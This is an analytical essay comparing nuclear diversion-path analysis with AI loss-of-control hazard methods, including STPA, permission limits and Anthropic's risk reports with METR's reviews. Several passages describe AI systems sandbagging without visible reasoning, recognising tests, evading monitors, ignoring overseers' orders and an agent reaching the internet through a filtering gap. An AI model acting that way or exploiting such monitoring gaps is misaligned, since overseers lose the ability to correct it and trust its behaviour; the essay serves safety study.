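In this example the error grows as the path gets longer. With six steps at the same site, the product rule gives a β of less than 2 per cent, while the true value is about 27 per cent. The method may therefore make long clandestine paths look safely covered when they are not. A state can also create the dependence deliberately by putting several steps in one place, much as Iraq concentrated hidden work at Tuwaitha. The same problem arises when several measures cover one step, since a satellite search and a site visit may both depend on the same tip about where to look.

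Dependence can help inspectors instead. A state that hides one step well may need purchases or transport that make another step more visible. The product rule would then overestimate the chance that inspectors miss the path.

Analysts can correct for a shared cause once they have identified it, as in the calculation above, but they then need to estimate how likely inspectors are to discover the site, another probability with little evidence behind it. An explicit guess is still better than an assumption of independence that few readers will notice.

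### Complete only within the graph

Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) say in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* that their automatic procedure gives results in a "comprehensive and non-discriminative manner". The search itself is comprehensive, because a depth-first search of a finite graph finds every path that does not return to the same node. Nobody has to rely on an analyst's memory or imagination to list these paths.

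But the program cannot find a path that needs a missing edge. An edge may be missing because of a gap in the physical model, which the ESARDA Bulletin says covers "all known relevant processes". Analysts can also delete an edge by mistake, for example if they wrongly believe a country has no plant of a certain type. One missing edge may hide hundreds of paths, and the program will not report that any are missing.

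The graph does make such omissions easier to look for. Reviewers can examine the nodes and edges, which are far fewer than the 2,060 paths, and ask of any two forms of material whether some process could turn one into the other. This is a more definite task than asking a team whether it has thought of everything, though it still depends on what the reviewers know.

A graph can also leave out distinctions that matter to inspectors. In the paths from the 2015 test, clandestine enrichment is a single kind of step, whether the state uses centrifuges or the electromagnetic method that Iraq favoured. Inspectors who are good at finding centrifuge plants might then get credit for covering the electromagnetic route, which they would miss.

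The state in the game also follows only one path, whereas Iraq worked on at least five enrichment methods. A state that follows two paths is more likely to be detected, but it may still succeed if one fails, or it could collect part of the material from each.

The game also leaves out timing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which a state can commit several violations over a series of periods, while the inspector has a limited number of inspections. The state collects a reward for each successful violation, and the reward can be highest when it has diverted enough material for a bomb. At equilibrium, the inspector's strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. Inspectors can follow this strategy in practice because they don't need to know whether the state got away with a violation while they were absent.

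The group and its colleagues learned more about the limits of the graph when they extended the method to arms control. In *A strategic model for state compliance verification*, Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2016) allow paths to end in hidden weapons or some other military capability as well as in nuclear material. For countries that already have nuclear weapons, Allen and colleagues say the graph needs two more kinds of edge, one for diversion from the military fuel cycle and one for military processing. They also leave out clandestine processing where no agreement forbids it, so what counts as a path depends on what the state has promised.

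In November 2014, participants in a workshop at Ispra in Italy tried the approach on an imaginary treaty that let each of two states deploy up to 500 warheads. In one path, a state loaded declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, raising its deployed total from 500 to 660. Every warhead and aircraft was legal as long as it stayed in reserve, and no nuclear material changed form. A graph whose nodes are forms of nuclear material could not represent this path, so Allen and colleagues suggest using the status of weapons as nodes instead. They also could not set detection probabilities in advance, because the treaty specified no verification measures.

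According to the IAEA (2014), Hungary's support programme developed a separate model in which material flows through a network of pipes. Comparing the two models' paths for one country could reveal edges missing from one model, but not edges missing from both because of a gap in the physical model.

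## Hazard analysis applied to loss of control of AI

AI analysts have no counterpart to the IAEA's physical model, which supplied the processes for the Jülich group's graph. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered calculating the risk step by step, as analysts do for cyberattacks with ATT&CK, but concluded that this fails at every stage. Researchers have no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophe has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

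Researchers have therefore started from things they can already describe: the arrangements for overseeing an AI system, the access people give it, or the mistakes it makes in tests.

### How STPA works

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could become unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from a theory that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. A presentation on the website of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) gives the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing too early and commanded the descent engines to shut down. The engines obeyed the command while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

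Engineers use STPA in aviation, cars, railways and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers tried it part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. The method has four steps:

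1. Name the losses that the people responsible will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, through which commands, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
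4. Look for the causes of each unsafe command, and for reasons why a correct command might have no effect.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company can order a coding agent to stop. The order is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done damage. The engineer may have received the warning late, or received it promptly and then waited for a manager's approval. In other cases the order is correct and timely but does not get through, or the system does not respond to it. The failure of OpenAI's kill switch in September 2026 belongs in this last group.

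*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the search for causes a formal structure, partly to help analysts review a list for gaps and partly to help beginners who get stuck.

### A table of causes

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to work out what could cause people to lose control of a system that contains AI. They wanted to give researchers a common way to describe such cases and operators a set of prompts for analysing their own systems.

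They chose a very simple control structure, in which people oversee a system containing an AI, send it commands through one channel and receive information through another. They considered only the period when the system is operating. For each part of the control loop, they asked how an advanced AI could contribute to a loss of control.

| Part of the loop | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|
| How the overseers decide | Safety limits are missing or unsuitable; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the limits after a quiet period; they decide too slowly |
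| The overseers' picture of the AI | They are wrong about its goals, its abilities, how far good behaviour in tests will last, or how it behaves in new conditions |
| The system containing the AI | The AI pursues only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently, has other goals, or understands the intended goals better than the overseers do |
| The channels | Commands or information are wrong, missing or late, or authentication fails |

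Barrett and colleagues describe 16 scenarios of these kinds, and 11 of them concern the overseers' decisions or beliefs. A catalogue of attack techniques would probably leave out most of these 11, such as a company relaxing its rules after an uneventful year, because they involve no attack. But the proportion also reflects a convention of STPA, which can record a deceptive AI as a false belief held by its overseers.

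The full table has just over 20 rows, and each uses the same placeholder for the hazard, a safety constraint "X" that the system does not meet, so users have to supply the hazards themselves. Operators can read the table from effect to cause, and people who write rules for AI can read it from cause to effect. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and do not claim it is exhaustive.

They left out senior managers and regulators, AI systems that oversee other systems, and interactions between several AI agents. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) has since applied STPA to a threat model with multiple agents.

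### The bomb-threat example

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent or take it out of service.

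The overseers could act unsafely by leaving an inadequate agent in service, updating it unnecessarily, acting too late, or putting it back into service too soon. Using the table, the researchers found 13 scenarios that could lead to these actions. In one, developers have trained the agent to value privacy, so it does not flag chats when doing so would identify the people involved.

In another scenario, the overseers order the agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent ignores the order because it has learned that complying would swamp the staff with false alarms. If the overseers then force it to comply, the staff will be more likely to miss a planned bombing. An analyst who looked only for disobedience would blame the agent and overlook the dangerous order.

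This example was the only test of the table. Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many of the rows fitted. That is weak evidence, because they chose a case with the same simple structure as the table and did the analysis themselves. They did not compare the result with real incidents or with a list that other people had made without the table.

### STPA inside an AI company

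Mylius had already applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for AI control. In the sketch, an AI company lets a model it does not trust run research experiments, and risks losing its confidential code. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards, focused on one and traced four unsafe actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a software bug, and others were organisational. For example, security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to stop a project that research managers want to finish.

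Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The sketch is a poor benchmark for this because, as Mylius acknowledges, it was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The paper proposes a stronger test, in which one or two people at an AI company would do an STPA and compare the results with the hazards the company already knew about.

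Carlucci and colleagues show how quickly the lists grow. They modelled a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, with three controllers and seven commands. The agent counts as a controller because it changes the company's code. Asking four questions about each command gave 28 combinations, from which they derived 22 unsafe commands. With the help of a language model, they then produced about 250 scenarios. These were too detailed to be useful, so a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types (the published table has 35).

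A reader can check that no combination is missing, as with the 16 paths in the 1978 handbook. This check covers only the commands in the diagram, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw the diagram differently. They say the methods let readers inspect these judgements but do not remove them.

They also used two related methods. The first is used to check whether a company's plans assign every responsibility to somebody. In public documents from AI developers, they found a named role that could expand a model's use before a full audit, but no named role that could restrict use. Companies may have such a role without disclosing it. The second, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is used to look for problems that build up while everything works normally. For instance, a company may upgrade its model overnight but keep monitoring tuned to the old one.

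### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, start from what people give an AI system. They set its capabilities aside because researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. They recommend that anyone deploying a system review three things:

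- **Deployment context** is the combination of a use and a setting. Transcribing old military documents is much less dangerous than helping to select military targets, though both take place in the armed forces. Deployers should decide whether the context is high-stakes and how a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Deployers should ask whether the task requires each one, and consider every action it would make possible.
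- **Permissions** are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances. A system might have permission to read a social media site but not to post on it. Deployers should grant only what the task requires, and weigh the benefits of any further permission against the loss of human oversight.

Deployers should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

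The evidence behind the framework is a review of 130 works on the risks of AI. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted the 12 by severity, meaning how many people would suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm. Each score is

score = 100 × log(cost) / log($550 trillion)

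A scenario that costs $1.4 billion scores 62. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from a US government risk assessment and treat anything below it as a "deviation". They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost for both scores. The graph therefore ranks the scenarios by cost alone and cannot show one that would cost little but be very hard to stop.

The review also supplied part of the list of high-stakes contexts. Two of the 12 scenarios involved critical infrastructure and two involved the military. Stix and colleagues added AI research because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it. This list shows where experts imagine disasters, which may not be where control is most likely to fail.

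The advice to limit access has a firmer basis, since security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, granting only the access a task needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three similar factors: the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, the AI's access and its permissions. It also warns that deployers may face pressure to loosen such limits when those limits are expensive or slow to develop.

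### Working back from wrong answers

A deployer who follows this advice still has to decide which permissions to remove first. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest using the mistakes that models make in tests. (Pistillo also worked on the playbook.) Their method has three steps:

1. Test the AI system on questions that resemble its intended work.
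2. Take the wrong answers that are statistically significant, and list the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on them.
3. Restrict those that the wrong actions require and the correct action does not.

For permissions, the candidates for restriction are

R = (W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ) − C

where each W is the set of permissions that one wrong answer requires, and C is the set that the correct answer requires.

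In Pistillo and colleagues' example, an AI system helps an intelligence agency handle classified notes. An analyst with clearance for secret material asks for a summary of a top-secret briefing, but some lines of the notes have no classification marking. The system can choose from four answers, and the correct one is to propose markings for a person to review and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the system might have. A deployer could block all three wrong answers and still allow the correct one by removing just the permission to edit the notes and the permission to summarise unmarked lines.

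This question is the only demonstration, and Pistillo and colleagues report no results from any model. They present the method as a complement to more rigorous work and acknowledge the usual weaknesses of such tests, including bias, lack of realism and poor coverage.

The method also cannot help when a wrong action needs no more permissions than the correct one. A system that misreports a properly marked line uses the same permissions as one that summarises it accurately, so there is no extra permission to remove. In a multiple-choice test, the question writers also write the wrong answers, so the model's errors can show which of those answers deserve attention but cannot add a threat that the writers did not think of.

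### Finding and ranking threats

| | STPA | Context, affordances and permissions | Backchaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A diagram of who controls what | A planned use of an AI system | Wrong answers in a test |
| Source of threats | Fixed questions about each command | Actions that each affordance makes possible | Actions described in the wrong answers |
| Basis for ranking | None built in | How high the stakes are | Which errors are statistically significant |
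| Likely omissions | Commands and connections missing from the diagram | Uses of an affordance that nobody considers | Situations missing from the test |

STPA has the most definite procedure for generating threats but helps least in ranking them. Mylius suggests that a company choose the losses it cares about most and analyze only the unsafe commands that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues leave their scenarios unranked because, in their view, estimates of severity and likelihood require records that only the companies have, and figures based on public information would look more precise than they are.

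That restraint is sensible, but it leaves a safety team with a long list and no way to prioritize it. Nuclear analysts can at least rank paths by how long they would take, whereas STPA identifies commands that could come too late but doesn't estimate how late they would be.

### Accident methods and deliberate opponents

STPA grew out of work on accidents, but its definitions can also cover deliberate harm. The INCOSE presentation defines safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones. STPA also does not depend on how often things go wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. An unsafe command therefore stays on the list even if the circumstances that make it dangerous are unlikely, which is useful against an opponent who might bring them about.

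Many of the findings also apply regardless of the AI system's motive. For example, a stop order that takes half an hour to arrive is a problem whether the agent is careless or scheming.

Barrett and colleagues defend their choice of STPA by comparing AI systems with people. Engineers already apply the method to organisations, where members may be deceptive or malicious and one chief executive controls thousands of people who can collectively do far more than the executive can. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it pursues a goal and how widely it can deceive. They leave open whether their framework could apply to AI that surpasses people, since there can be no evidence on this yet. They argue that if such a system were uncontrollable, the analysis might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

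The comparison with organisations is reasonable, but the study excludes the cases where that comparison most needs testing: people who deliberately subvert controls and AI agents that collude across separate systems.

A larger difficulty is that analysts using STPA examine unsafe commands one at a time, whereas an opponent can choose when to act. If a safeguard is down 1 per cent of the time, a random error will coincide with the gap about once in 100 cases. An opponent who can recognise the gap may need only one attempt. For this reason the 1978 handbook had analysts take the thief's point of view, while analysts using STPA mostly take the overseer's. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate AI agents, warns that hazard analysis and defence against attackers use different threat models and methods, so "coverage in one is not coverage in the other".

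Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar limit to FRAM, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI system that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. STPA does not assume this, so it can find weak points that an opponent could exploit, but a completed analysis does not rule out an opponent exploiting several of them together.

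Backchaining is the least suitable of these methods for a scheming system, which might answer the test questions correctly and so leave no errors to work back from. Pistillo and colleagues list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the method's limitations. Restrictions on affordances and permissions depend much less on the system's motives, because it cannot use access it does not have, as long as the restrictions hold. Stix and colleagues expect this protection to weaken over time, because more capable systems will be more useful with broader access and may eventually persuade people to grant it or bypass the restrictions themselves.

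## Risk reports by AI developers and their outside reviews

Outside researchers usually have to analyse hazards at a hypothetical AI company, whereas Anthropic has the logs, training records and staff to analyse a real one. Since 2025 it has published risk reports in which it names a limited number of ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and argues about how likely each one is. These reports are the closest public work on AI to a nuclear plant's diversion path analysis.

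### The nine pathways of 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic completed the first report in the series, a pilot on its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The report covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes cases where people with harmful intentions play a central role.

The nine pathways fall into five groups: undermining safety research, tampering with software or with the training of later models, leaking confidential information, operating outside the company's control, and distorting the work of other AI developers or of governments. Each pathway ends at an intermediate outcome that could make a catastrophe possible, much as the IAEA's acquisition paths end when a country has material for a weapon.

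Anthropic chose nine pathways that it considered "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. Seven concern the use of models inside Anthropic, where models are likely to get powerful access earliest. Sufficient representativeness is a standard for judging a finished list and gives no procedure for producing one. Two teams could not each rebuild Anthropic's list by combining the same attributes, as they could with the 16 general paths in the 1978 handbook.

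Anthropic's pathways are also much broader than a nuclear analyst's. Each covers many sequences of actions that could lead to the same outcome, and the report does not try to list those sequences. This keeps the list of pathways short and avoids publishing instructions, but a listed pathway can include a sequence that no one has considered.

### How often and how difficult

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single action would be. It then compared these estimates with three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide evidence of its actions during complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

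The first two claims count against pathways that require difficult actions, and the third counts against pathways that require the same misbehaviour in many separate settings. Frequent misbehaviour also gives monitors more chances to notice it. With a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, and if the attempts are independent, monitors have a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 50. But Anthropic accepts that a model might sometimes underperform deliberately without any visible reasoning about it, which would leave nothing for its monitors to detect. Repeated attempts of this kind would be hardly more likely to be caught than a single one.

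Leaking information was the only pathway that required neither frequent nor difficult actions, so the general claims offered the least reassurance about it. Anthropic thought this pathway was the most likely to cause a significant incident but the furthest from a catastrophe. Anthropic was not confident in any ranking of the pathways by expected harm, and its staff could not agree on a precise probability for the overall risk.

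Anthropic graded the factors that made each pathway less likely as strong, moderate or weak. Two factors appear for all nine pathways, and this table counts their grades:

| Mitigating factor | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's lack of any tendency to do this | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The argument therefore relied more on the model's good tendencies than on Anthropic's ability to catch bad ones. Nuclear safeguards analysis and AI control both leave out intention. Excluding the first row for that reason would leave strong monitoring on only one pathway, although limits on the model's abilities and access would still count.

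The evidence about abilities came partly from three tests. In one, Opus 4 had to carry out an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. With extended reasoning switched on, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of the three tests, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results.

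The pilot usefully lists events that would cast doubt on its conclusions. These include a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a relevant use in which fewer than 25 technical staff could properly see what the model was doing. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were already outside the report's scope when Anthropic finished it. The list serves the same purpose as the notes nuclear teams kept on rejected paths.

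### Eight pathways and eight claims

Anthropic published three more reports in the first four months of 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used eight pathways. The broader *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered sabotage alongside other threats, such as the automation of research. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

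Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) organises its case on misalignment around eight general claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report also lists eight pathways and includes a category for unlisted ones.

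Anthropic's position on completeness has changed. In 2025 it declined to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks" was sufficient, and argued instead that the same evidence would largely cover any other severe pathway. In August 2026 it made "Threat modeling is sufficient" the seventh of its eight claims. The argument for this claim takes about two pages, compared with about twelve on whether models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The LessWrong post calls the argument unsatisfying. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit a report that depends mainly on general properties of the models. Those properties, if they hold, protect even against pathways nobody has thought of, but the case against several pathways weakens at once if one of them turns out to be false.

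Anthropic expresses likelihood in words, calling severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". How well these weaker claims support the stronger one depends on how independent their evidence is. For example, if each claim starts from even odds, and "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 35 per cent, four independent pieces of evidence would together bring the probability below 2 per cent. If they all depended on the same tests, it might stay near 20 per cent. The four claims draw on different sources, including experience with earlier models and experiments with deliberately harmful training. But Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of these sources at once.

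Anthropic raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This change shows that the company does not always choose the most flattering rating.

### What METR found

METR, the independent evaluator that also investigated Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, has reviewed the reports since the pilot. Each time, it has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on sabotage and misalignment but objected to parts of the argument.

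| Report | Pathways | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Opus 4 | 9 | Very low but not negligible | Risk is low; one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence |
| February 2026, on Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed; several supporting claims are weak |
| August 2026, on models up to 15 July | 8, plus unlisted ones | Low | Risk is low; method open to question |

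METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and recommended incident tracking, more tests and filtering of training data. Anthropic largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern.

METR (2026) said of Opus 4.6 that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Weeks of public use are fairly good evidence about what a model can do, because thousands of people try to get the most out of it. But they are much weaker evidence about rare or hidden misbehaviour, which might produce no visible incident.

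METR's clearest example of a missing pathway concerns a different part of the February risk report, on the danger that AI could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had considered full automation but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about the model's usefulness, but METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

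An inadequate argument in a risk report is worrying even when its conclusion is correct. The developer may use the same kind of argument for the next model, for which the conclusion could be wrong, and a reader of the report could not tell the two cases apart.

METR had very different levels of access when it reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

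The November review of the part on automated research drew on much more evidence. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Reviewers who only read a report can notice a gap in its logic, as METR did in May, but they are less likely to notice a pathway that depends on a fact the company has left out.

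### What the public cannot see

Anthropic redacted parts of the pilot because they could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercially sensitive information. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text, and Anthropic asked METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate. For one pathway, the public version says only that Anthropic redacted one weak mitigating factor, so readers at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the report on Opus 4.6.

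Redaction had a much larger effect on METR's work in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, and outsiders cannot tell how much each concern contributed. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR without seeing the evidence.

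A public summary can also mislead without any redaction marks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

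Anthropic publishes its conclusions about how safe its models are, along with much of its argument, but it withholds some of the evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check those conclusions. The Department of Energy did roughly the reverse with diversion path analysis, keeping the results secret although the method was public.

### What a safety case has to show

OpenAI has moved towards more formal arguments. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gave the main role to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommended safeguards. Company leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversaw their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical'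 Cyber Threshold* that by August, OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and staged reviews. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each move changes who uses the model and what it can reach, so an argument that is sound at one stage may fail at the next. For example, a safety case that depends entirely on a sandbox would not cover a model that staff use on the company's code.

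A safety case has to state what use it covers and what outcome it rules out or makes acceptably unlikely. It then has to show that the developer has dealt with every route to that outcome. Some routes may be beyond the model's abilities, while safeguards may block others or reveal them in time. The case also has to give the evidence for each step and the assumptions behind it.

If the probabilities are small, the total risk is approximately

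R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + u

where r₁ to rₙ are the risks from the listed pathways and u is the risk from all the others. Suppose that eight listed pathways each have a risk of 0.1 per cent, and that u is 1 per cent. The total is 1.8 per cent, but a case that ignores u will report 0.8 per cent. If the developer then halves the risk of every listed pathway, the reported figure also halves, while the true total falls only to 1.4 per cent. Nothing inside the case reveals the error, because each step of the argument may be perfectly sound. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so through a gap in the network filtering. On the day before, a case that covered every exit the company knew about would have looked complete.

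Staged reviews may catch such a gap if each stage starts with a new search for pathways and considers what staff have seen the model do. If reviewers only update the evidence for the previous list, a pathway missing at the first stage will probably still be missing at release. In 2025, Anthropic used general evidence about the model to limit u. That works for unlisted pathways that face the same obstacles as the listed ones, but fails for one that needs neither skill nor repetition.

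Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can yet verify such arguments. Cotra considers AI companies' claims about loss of control "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks outside investigators should for now put less effort into checking the claims in safety cases and more into producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

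### Who should do the analysis

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. Anthropic's pilot drew on details of training, internal monitoring and security that it has never fully published. For its autumn assessment, METR had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff to learn how a company of thousands works. Insiders can also rule out unworkable paths quickly, as they did in the 1974 trial of diversion path analysis, and developers can repair a weakness as soon as they find it. They sometimes disclose more than they have to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the August report with revealing alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

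The objection is that a developer has a lot to lose from a bad result, which could delay a product or strengthen the case for regulation. Under the 1978 handbook's rule against analysing one's own functions, the people who train or monitor Claude could not judge that training or monitoring. Anthropic partly meets this concern by using a separate internal team as well as METR. Its August report also includes a review by Claude, which is a much clearer breach of the rule. Claude may well notice mistakes in the text, but its approval is weak evidence that it is not scheming.

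METR's independence is in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, with about 35 staff, and too closely tied to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. It takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of Anthropic's models for research. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

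METR's record counts against the harsher parts of this criticism. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, identified a miscounted survey answer and told readers how much Anthropic redacted. The point about access is harder to answer, because even a rigorous reviewer has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can end its access.

Anthropic has responded by offering more access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. A legal right of entry would remove the weakness Gyges identifies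 because a company could not withdraw it, as it can a voluntary commitment.

Outside review can help even before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set of transcripts that their first search had missed.

Outsiders can also write the analysis themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside team can compare several companies, which no developer can easily do, and need not start from any developer's list of pathways. But it still needs the companies to tell it what their agents can access and how they monitor those agents.

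The strongest arrangement would probably combine the two, with developers supplying the facts and a first analysis, and outsiders with secure access drawing up their own list. Somebody would still have to judge the outsiders. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly, but accepts that this has limits. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

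## Which assumptions of the nuclear method hold for AI

Outsiders who draw up their own list of threats from AI need a method. Searches of research papers and the wider web up to December 2026 found no public study that applies nuclear diversion path analysis or acquisition path analysis to AI oversight. Companies or governments may have done such work privately or under another name.

The closest match is *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which examines how someone could attack the human overseers and their tools. It uses standard cybersecurity threat modelling, which involves diagramming how data flows through the oversight system, examining the system from an attacker's point of view, and choosing countermeasures. The paper mentions that a powerful AI agent that someone has successfully attacked could itself try to evade oversight.

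Without a direct trial of the nuclear method on AI, the best evidence comes from an attempt to apply the method in a neighbouring field and from published work on how AI differs from nuclear material.

### What the move to arms reduction required

At the 2014 workshop in Ispra, specialists in nuclear verification tried acquisition path analysis on an imaginary treaty that limited two nuclear-armed states to 500 deployed warheads each. Allen and colleagues report that the specialists could keep the idea of a network of paths but had to reconsider much of what the IAEA assumes.

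The imaginary treaty had no agreed significant quantity. A few warheads above its limit of 500 might threaten nobody, but even one could be a sign of cheating on a much larger scale. Allen and colleagues suggest one quantity for detection and another for strategic stability, and say that states would need a way to agree on both. A quantity that suits a limit of 500 may also be wrong if the limit is lowered.

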